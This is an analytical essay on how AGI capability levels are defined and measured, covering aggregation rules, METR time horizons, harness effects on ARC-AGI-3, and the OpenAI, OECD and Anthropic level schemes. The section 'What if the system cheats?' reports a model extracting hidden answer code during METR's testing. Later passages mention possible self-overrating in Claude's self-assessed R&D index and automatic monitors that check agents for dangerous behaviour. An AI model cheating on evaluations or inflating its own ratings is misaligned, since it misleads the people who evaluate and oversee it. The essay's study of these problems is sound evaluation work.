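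The same appendix is more useful for showing that the choice of mean can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, and its ordinary average is slightly higher, at 58 to 57. But Claude wins on the geometric mean, by 42 to 40, and on the harmonic mean, by 17 to 11. Much of Claude's lead on the harmonic mean comes from a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which it scored 1.6 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 percent. That small difference affects the result more than the much larger one on a test of reading computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent. A strict rule can therefore depend on results barely distinguishable from luck.

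### How many people would pass?

One way to judge a rule is to apply it to people. If scores on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, 1 person in 11 would be.

The second figure follows from a simple model. A person's score on each of ten abilities is a random number for that ability minus a random number that all ten share, with all eleven drawn independently from the same bell curve. Half of the variation in each score comes from the shared number, so the correlation between any two scores is 0.5. The median score is zero, so the person is above the median on all ten abilities only if the shared number is the lowest of the eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1 in 11. By the same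 reasoning, the number of abilities on which a person beats the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

| Rule | People who pass if abilities are unrelated | People who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| On at least nine | 1% | 18% |
| On at least eight | 5% | 27% |
| On at least six | 38% | 45% |

At the illustrative correlation of 0.5, a framework that demanded median performance on 90 percent of abilities would exclude about four people in five, so a rule can be much stricter than its name suggests. That may be the right standard for a machine meant to replace many different workers, but it is too high for one meant to be as capable as a typical person.

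Testers could use this to choose the share instead of guessing it. They would give the whole set of tests to the reference group and require the system to pass as many abilities as a typical member does. The method works only if the same people take every test, so it would suit Burnell and colleagues' single representative sample but not Morris and colleagues' separate group of skilled adults for each task.

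### Levels of generality and level gates

Other frameworks use broader categories instead of a percentage. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count domains, which are groups of related tasks, and define five levels above zero.

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | master one task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
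| G.3 | work successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | work successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | none |

This is more informative than a choice between narrow and general, and adding another hundred chess problems could not make a system more general. But nobody has a list of all the domains, so testers could still create a majority by dividing them differently. The levels also cover the widest ranges where the distinctions matter most for AGI. ChatGPT-3.5 and a much more capable model with tools are both at G.3. At G.4, a system that handles 51 percent of domains gets the same grade as one that handles 99 percent, and the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues expect falls between the two.

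*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which strength in one group of abilities can't make up for weakness in another. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score for each family is its lowest score on any test set in that family. To reach a level, the system has to clear a threshold, or "gate", in every family, and still clear it when testers vary the tests somewhat. If every gate were set at 30, GPT-5 would fail because of its zero for memory storage, however well it did at mathematics.

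Gates suit compulsory abilities, because each family can have its own threshold. Testers could set a high gate for knowing when to ask for help and a low one for judging music. But the more gates a system has to pass, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. Suppose a system has a 95 percent chance of clearing any one gate. If the results are independent, it will clear all ten gates in 60 percent of attempts, and it would clear 47 in only 9 percent.

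Taking the lowest score in each family makes this worse over time, because a new test set can lower a system's level but never raise it. A benchmark that keeps growing would therefore tend to demote systems that have not changed. Chojecki gives no threshold values or test data, so no current system can be assigned a level. To reach the level labelled "AGI", a system must also keep improving itself without help, which most definitions of AGI do not require.

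### Failing hard tasks and failing easy ones

Under all of these rules, it doesn't matter which tasks a system fails. Suppose two systems each pass 80 of 100 tasks. One fails the 20 hardest, which few people can do either, while the other fails 20 that almost any adult finds easy. The second is much less like a general intelligence, but both get the same result.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define a system as fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if it solves none beyond it. They treat capability as a separate quantity, so an assistant that can do every simple thing but nothing complicated is general without being very capable.

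They illustrate the idea with two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks of four questions each. By their definition, agent B is more general, although agent A looks more general because it gets something right on every task while B fails two completely. Regrouping the 24 questions into four subjects shows that A fails every question in one of them. Sorting the questions by difficulty shows that B does consistently well on the easy ones and then drops sharply, while A makes mistakes at every level.

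To measure this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot the share of tasks that a system solves, ψ, against difficulty, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1 divided by the curve's spread, which measures how far the curve departs from the ideal of staying at 100 percent and then dropping straight to zero. Generality alone cannot define a level. Under an earlier version of the measure, in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and one that solves everything up to difficulty 5 both get infinite generality, though the second can do much more.

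Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also argue that averages hide important differences, and they offer this formula for the spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, and generality is again 1/S. Under this formula, the system that is perfect up to difficulty 2 has a generality of about 1.2, and the one that is perfect up to difficulty 5 has a generality of about 0.3. The more capable system scores lower because it solves harder tasks, even though neither system has any gaps. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend both systems to have the highest generality, so a framework that adopted the idea would need a formula that gives this result.

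The framework would also have to define what makes a task difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be measured either from the task itself, for example by how much memory it requires, or by how many others can do it. Remembering yesterday's conversation is easy for people, so GPT-5's inability to do it is a large gap in its generality if the others are people, but it hardly counts if they are language models of the same period, for which the task is one of the hardest. Since AGI is judged by comparison with people, difficulty for people is the better measure.

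Even then, the measure cannot replace a broad task set. In one comparison, which used a small artificial test environment, simple learning programs scored as more general than the humans who took the same test, and as similarly capable. The programs had fewer gaps on those tasks but could not have held a conversation.

A framework could improve on a single percentage by requiring a system to pass nearly all the tasks that 90% of adults can do, but only half of the tasks that 50% of adults can do. This would fit Morris and colleagues' view that failing at something people can typically do is evidence that a system hasn't reached a level. It would also stop developers from making up for failures on basic tasks with successes on tasks that few people can do.

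### Should there be a total at all?

A framework could instead publish a profile without a total, as Burnell and colleagues do. Chojecki treats the list of family scores as the main result and a total as optional. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside the coherence score.

A profile is especially useful for deciding what precautions a system needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, ability to affect their surroundings, complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. Adding up the four levels gives 14 for Waymo's car and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they need different safeguards because the car can injure someone on a road, while the chatbot can affect many kinds of work. The order in which a system gains its abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that strong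 knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that does not yet have strong ethical reasoning, and a total would not reveal that combination.

Sometimes a profile is enough to rank two systems. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and ties on the other three, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Close rivals are harder to rank, because each is usually better at something. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't be ranked without a rule, and if the framework doesn't include one, journalists and marketing departments will choose their own.

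A total would also help policymakers, because a law that applies from a certain level needs a clear test of whether a system has reached it, and ten separate scores do not provide one. A law aimed at a specific danger would often do better to refer to a single ability, such as knowledge of chemistry. But that would not work for a policy on broad job losses, which depend on many abilities at once.

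Forecasters can predict when AI will reach the human median on each ability, but those predictions do not determine when it will reach the median on all of them. Suppose each of ten abilities has an 80 percent chance of reaching the median by 2030. The chance that all ten will is about 11 percent if they develop independently and 80 percent if they all depend on the same breakthrough. Anyone who wants a forecast of AGI therefore has to ask about the combination directly and state the aggregation rule in the question.

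A framework can publish both if it fixes the rule before testing and shows which abilities decided the result. For example, the rule might set a pass mark of 50, require a system to pass eight of the ten abilities, and set a minimum score of 20 on every ability. GPT-5's entry would then show that it passed five abilities and that its memory storage score was below the minimum, which would have kept it from the level even if it had passed the other nine.

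## How reliably must it pass, and with how much help?

Every rule for combining results assumes that someone has already decided which tasks the system passed. That decision depends on how often the system must succeed and how many attempts, how much time, how much money and which tools it gets. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on software tasks that take an expert between an hour and a half and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore passes about two thirds of these tasks if one success is enough, but only about one third if it must succeed every time.

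### How METR measures a time horizon

METR leaves the required success rate open and measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's plainer account, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

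METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which number over a hundred and mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours, it counts as a six-hour task, because 6 is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9. METR then runs the AI system six times on each task, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

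P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is *h*, since P is one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which P is 80 percent.

| System | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
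| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The first two rows are METR's estimates on its original task set, and the third uses a larger set. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable even on that set, so Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is only a lower limit.

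At a 50 percent success rate, Opus 4.5 can do tasks more than twice as long as GPT-5 can, but at 80 percent it is barely ahead. The required success rate can also change which system ranks first. Before GPT-5, according to a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Grok 4 could do the longest tasks at 50 percent, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the lead at 80 percent.

Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the horizon. Extending the curve that fits Opus 4.5's two figures gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 percent and about 7 seconds at 99 percent. Both are extrapolations, and the second is especially unreliable. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If mistakes in the instructions make 2 tasks in 100 impossible, even a perfect system scores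 only 98 percent.

### What success rate is high enough?

The success rate a system needs depends partly on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and checking the system's attempt takes one. If the attempt is wrong, the person notices and does the whole task themselves. Checking takes a quarter as long as the task, so trying the system first saves time on average if it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. If checking takes three hours, the system has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time. When an error can cause harm before anyone can check the work, as with a payment to the wrong account, even 99 percent may be too low.

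Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a good one. A programmer can run several versions of a piece of code and keep the one that works, but a patient given six different diagnoses can't tell which is correct. A framework should therefore count only the first attempt unless the task comes with a way to check the answer.

Some testers instead require success on every attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could be from 62.5 percent, if it always got the other questions wrong, to 92.5 percent, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The stricter figure is more useful to someone who has to rely on the answers, but it isn't comparable with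 a single-attempt score.

### How reliable are people?

A system that fails a fifth of the time may still compare well with people, who also fail. METR bases its task lengths mostly on people who succeeded. Suppose two others had tried the six-hour task above and given up. The success rate for people would then be 60 percent, and a system that succeeds half the time would be nearly as reliable as they are. A 50 percent horizon does not show this, because it gives only the system's success rate. METR also asks people to work as quickly as possible, which may cause mistakes they would avoid in their jobs.

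People typically do much worse on ARC-AGI-3 than the claim that humans can solve every game suggests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Players also lose points for unnecessary moves, so this doesn't mean people failed half the games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the records are public, so others can check the estimate.

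A framework could set the required success rate for each task at the rate the reference group achieves. A system that books the right flight 80 percent of the time would then fail if 95 percent of adults can do it, while a system that finds a particular bug 40 percent of the time would pass if 30 percent of skilled programmers can find it in a day. To measure how consistent one person is, testers would need several versions of each task, because people remember their first attempt.

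### Do longer horizons carry over to real work?

METR has extended its tests beyond the old 16-hour limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

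The models did much worse when success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for all cognitive work would average over these differences, and METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

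OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a much shorter horizon. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on those records, reports that the company's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35 percent of those that would take 4 to 8. If a curve like METR's applies, these figures imply a horizon of about two hours at 50 percent and about a quarter of an hour at 80 percent. Two points allow only a rough estimate, but both horizons are far shorter than a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from this kind of evidence that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

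The gap probably has several causes. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, while real research often has neither. METR also times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who knows the code might finish one of its week-long tasks in a day or two, so part of the gap may come from using different reference groups. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may hand over different tasks as the models improve, which makes the trend in its figures hard to interpret. A framework that used time horizons would have to state how skilled the people it timed were and how well they knew the project.

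### What if the system cheats?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends almost entirely on how testers treat such attempts.

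| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest rests on the assumption that a model that found the answer could also have worked it out. The lowest rests on the assumption that it could not, although a model may take a shortcut on a task it could do honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

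An exam board that catches a candidate with the answer key disqualifies them, even if they might have passed without it. This makes sense for a licence, because the public has to be able to trust whoever holds it. Disqualification works less well for measuring progress, since a system could lose a level by getting better at finding bugs in the test. Testers could fix the bug, state what is forbidden, and run the task again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may disappear. If the system still cheats, the attempt should count as a failure, and testers should publish the cheating rate next to the level.

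This would be slow, especially for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to repair and repeat. Discarding a task also matters more when the test set is small. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested capabilities on five tasks over ten working days. Discarding one because of cheating would have removed a fifth of the tasks.

### One model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent

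The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the same private games with two harnesses and six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
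| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry written notes from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

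ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because they all play under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from the other harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

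But conditions that are fair for comparing rival companies' models may put machines at a disadvantage when testers compare them with people. A person who plays one of these games remembers why they made their last move. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every turn, because the official harness discarded its private reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Both are ordinary settings in OpenAI's products, and neither gives the model any information about the games.

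The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a harness handmade for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had supplied much of the skill. ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses because it wanted to test the model's intelligence, not the builders'.

### Should testers grade the model or the whole system?

Burnell and colleagues argue for grading the whole system. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and testers may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. Even if they could, testing the model alone would be a poor measure of a product that people always use with its tools switched on. The human brain also consists of parts with different functions, and nobody tests them one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

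The drawback, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model seems more intelligent whenever someone builds a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Levels would then apply to products rather than models. The same model could be rated Expert in one company's app and Competent in another's, and a software update could change its level.

That seems acceptable if testers name the harness when they publish the level and prevent anyone from designing it for the test. Developers could submit one harness before they see the private tasks and use it unchanged for the whole set. This would allow the settings that OpenAI uses in its products but exclude a program written for one game. The bare model's score would still help researchers work out what caused an improvement, so testers could publish both scores, as ARC Prize now does.

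They should also repeat each test. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run rather than an average. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether that difference is a real effect or luck.

A framework should also fix the spending limit in advance and report what each system spent. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet every run in the table cost more than that at the listed prices. Spending more does not always produce a better result. In the Standard harness, the cheapest run scored highest, possibly because a model that does more reasoning before each move needs fewer moves.

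### Adding time to the percentiles

METR's method uses time to measure the difficulty of tasks. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, used time differently in his 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts given time *t* for each. A one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short text better than most experts could in a minute, while a one-month AGI would have to do something like starting a company better than most experts could in a month.

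The definition already contains a percentile, since beating most experts means being above the 50th, so it would fit easily into the DeepMind grid. Suppose testers ask a system and 100 lawyers to draft the same contract, and vary how long the lawyers have.

| Time the lawyers have | Lawyers the system beats | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95 | Expert |
| 1 hour | 60 | Competent |
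| 1 day | 20 | below Competent |

All three results describe the same draft. The system drops two levels because lawyers do better work when they have more time. If the framework sets no time limit, a company could choose the first row for its advertising and a critic could choose the third. If the framework publishes all three, a law firm can see that the system is good for a quick first draft but cannot replace a day of a lawyer's work.

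METR's time horizon needs tasks that people can finish and a computer can mark as right or wrong. A t-AGI test can use an essay or a research plan, because the judges only have to decide whose work is better. It also shows how much people improve with more time, which a pass or fail does not. But it needs many more human judges, and they may disagree.

Ngo's definition limits the people's time but not the system's. Giving both the same time would be simple, but it would rarely constrain AI systems, which are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Testers could instead let the system spend as much as the people earn. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. A cost limit suits an employer deciding whether to automate a job. It is less suitable for measuring ability, because a system could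 rise a level when its developer cut the price.

The work in a long task must also build on itself, as when fixing one fault in a program reveals another. Otherwise the longer time limits would test only how much work a system can get through. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

The biggest obstacle is the human baseline. Placing a system at the 99th percentile requires 299 people. If each spends a 40-hour week on one task, the total is 11,960 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The 90th percentile requires 29 people, whose combined time would be about seven months. A framework could probably use the higher percentiles only for tasks of a few hours or less. For tasks of a week or more, it might have to compare systems with the median person instead.

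## How do AI companies and public bodies set the levels they already use?

The companies and public bodies that already sort AI into levels mostly write a short description of each level and then decide which one fits a system, rather than recruiting 299 people to find the 99th percentile. This is cheap and works for tasks that no benchmark covers, but the result depends heavily on who decides and on what they must do once a system reaches a level.

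### OpenAI's five stages

PYMNTS reports that OpenAI presented a five-stage scale to its staff on July 9, 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Quartz and ForkLog, which also relied on Bloomberg, describe some of the stages differently.

| Stage | In OpenAI's document | In the other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | the same |
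| 2. Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | basic problem-solving at the level of someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | systems that can take actions | AI that can act for a user for several days |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and said it was close to the second. According to ForkLog, its leaders supported this by demonstrating new GPT-4 skills that they compared to human thinking. OpenAI published no test or pass mark for any stage, and the descriptions are too loose to serve as one. For example, a doctorate in medieval history doesn't make someone better at physics, and no doctorate may help if the problems are basic.

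OpenAI also measures something different at each stage. The first stage is about conversation, the second difficulty, the third acting alone, the fourth originality and the fifth scale. The ladder is therefore partly a forecast of the order in which abilities will arrive, and a system that gains them in another order has no clear place on it. Google DeepMind's grid instead keeps the same measure throughout and raises the percentile.

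The forecast started well. In autumn 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's o1 model had reached the second stage. Whether the later stages arrived in order depends on how "innovator" is defined. If innovators only have to aid invention, AlphaFold was doing so before ChatGPT came out, and the fourth stage preceded the first. If they have to innovate themselves, the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention are a plausible sign that AI has reached the fourth stage in mathematics. Yet the best system in the July results of the Remote Labor Index completed only about 16 percent of freelance projects, so AI seems to have become an innovator in mathematics before it became a dependable agent in many other fields.

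The third stage has become vaguer since 2024. *Defining AI Agents* quotes a 2026 definition in which OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This omits the earlier wording about acting for several days, so a program that books one restaurant table would qualify. The survey also found that researchers use "agent" for systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time. The older wording might have excluded a fast system that could finish a week's work in an hour, because it would never need to act for several days.

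ForkLog reports that OpenAI might adjust its levels after feedback. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes one of OpenAI's more recent goals, which is to build an AI researcher by March 2028. That goal does not refer to the levels, but such a system would presumably fall around the fourth.

Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that none of the five stages is labelled AGI. The last stage seems too high a threshold for AGI, since no single person can do the work of an airline. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI only has to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Most jobs don't involve inventing anything, so a very reliable agent could meet that definition at the third stage.

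### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators, which it published in 2025 so that policymakers could compare AI with people. The indicators cover nine abilities. Three concern the physical world: sight, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language; creativity; social skills; problem solving; critical thinking and metacognition; and knowledge, learning and memory.

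The OECD gives each ability its own scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago and that everyone agrees are now trivial for it. At level 5, a system can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's scales therefore stop at human equivalence, whereas OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's continue beyond what any one person can do.

The OECD relied on experts rather than a new test. Thirty-two wrote the technical chapters behind the scales, and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD could draw on thousands of existing language tests, but people still had to interpret the results. The language experts identified six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with speech or text, how many languages it covers, and how well it can retrieve knowledge, reason about it and learn. Each level describes a combination of these.

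The OECD's first ratings placed leading systems at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales, with large language models at level 3 for language. These ratings describe AI as of November 2024, before GPT-5 was released. A panel that takes months to agree on a rating will describe an earlier generation of AI, so each rating needs a date. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and invites experts to help improve them.

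To reach a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. The DeepMind grid has no such requirement for reliability, but the word "most" causes the same problem in both frameworks. If a system meets the level 4 description on four of the six language dimensions but reasons and learns only at level 2, one expert could reasonably rate it at level 4 because four is a majority, and another could refuse.

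The scales also overlap. Learning counts toward both the language scale and the scale for knowledge and memory, so a system that can't learn may lose a level on each. This matters little while the nine ratings stay separate, but averaging them would count the same weakness twice.

Level 1 of each OECD scale consists of what is trivial for AI, so it reflects the history of AI research, while level 5 reflects human ability. Because what is trivial for AI changes, the OECD would have to keep the 2024 descriptions fixed for later ratings to be comparable.

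### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. The index's levels come from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI wrote a similar list of more than sixty tasks for AI research, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

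| Automation level (AL) | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | nothing | everything |
| 1: Marginal | occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | work as before |
| 2: Assists | speeds up or improves parts of the task | drive most of it and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | large chunks of the task | direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4: Leads | most of the task, from a high-level request | supervise, correct and approve |
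| 5: Autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, a researcher decides which possible causes to investigate, asks Claude to check each one, and works out the cause from the results. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude to find and fix the fault, steps in if Claude takes a wrong approach, and approves the repair. "Leads" therefore doesn't mean that Claude chooses the research or works without people.

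Anthropic produced its figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic could have described the same work as over 90 percent automated, 26 percent automated or not automated at all, depending on the cut-off.

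The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is impressive, but Claude's capability need not have grown in proportion. If a lot of work was just below the border between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement could have moved much of it across. Over 64 percent of the work is now at AL3, so the figure could jump again for the same reason. Reporting the average level, or the share of work at every level, would make this easier to see.

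The index's most obvious weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of standard methods. A model may overrate its own contribution. Written records could also mislead an unbiased rater, because an AI agent logs every step, while a researcher may leave no record of coming up with the idea. Anthropic could test for this by asking staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often the ratings agreed.

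Human ratings would not settle everything, since Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The size of each task matters too. If AI leads 26 tasks out of 100, but they are the quick ones, it may lead only 5 percent of the hours. Epoch AI sensibly splits a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, but applying this rule requires forecasting when each part will be automated. The list also reflects how people work today, and Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need some of the tasks on it, such as writing a memo to summarise results.

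The index measures how Anthropic uses Claude, whereas Morris and colleagues grade what a system is capable of doing. On Epoch AI's scale, a company that requires a person to approve every result can never reach AL5, however capable its models become, while a company that stops checking could reach it with a worse model.

Human supervision can also shrink without disappearing. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automatic monitors check them for dangerous behaviour and refer about 50 cases a week to people. Staff still direct and approve the work, but the single label "a human supervises" could cover anything from a glance to an hour of careful review.

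### Levels that come with duties

A safety threshold is a level that obliges a developer to act. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical, which it applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

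In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps the standard from rising as AI tools improve. Anthropic's similar CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

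Developers can't test these thresholds by asking volunteers to build weapons, so they use substitutes, such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and judge what the results imply. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That May, Anthropic had similarly given Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed an earlier threshold resembling CB-1.

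This makes sense because leaving out needed safeguards can do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a company $10 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would do $10 billion of harm. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 1,000. It is also hard to rule out a danger by testing. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a model that fails a dangerous task 30 times in a row could still succeed up to 10 percent of the time, and an attacker might have a better harness than the testers did.

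Someone who claims to have built AGI should meet the opposite standard and show that the system passes. If a model has a 30 percent chance of being above a threshold, its developer should add the safeguards but shouldn't announce that the model has reached the level. The date of a company's first High model is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it marks when testers could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which may be well before a model has it.

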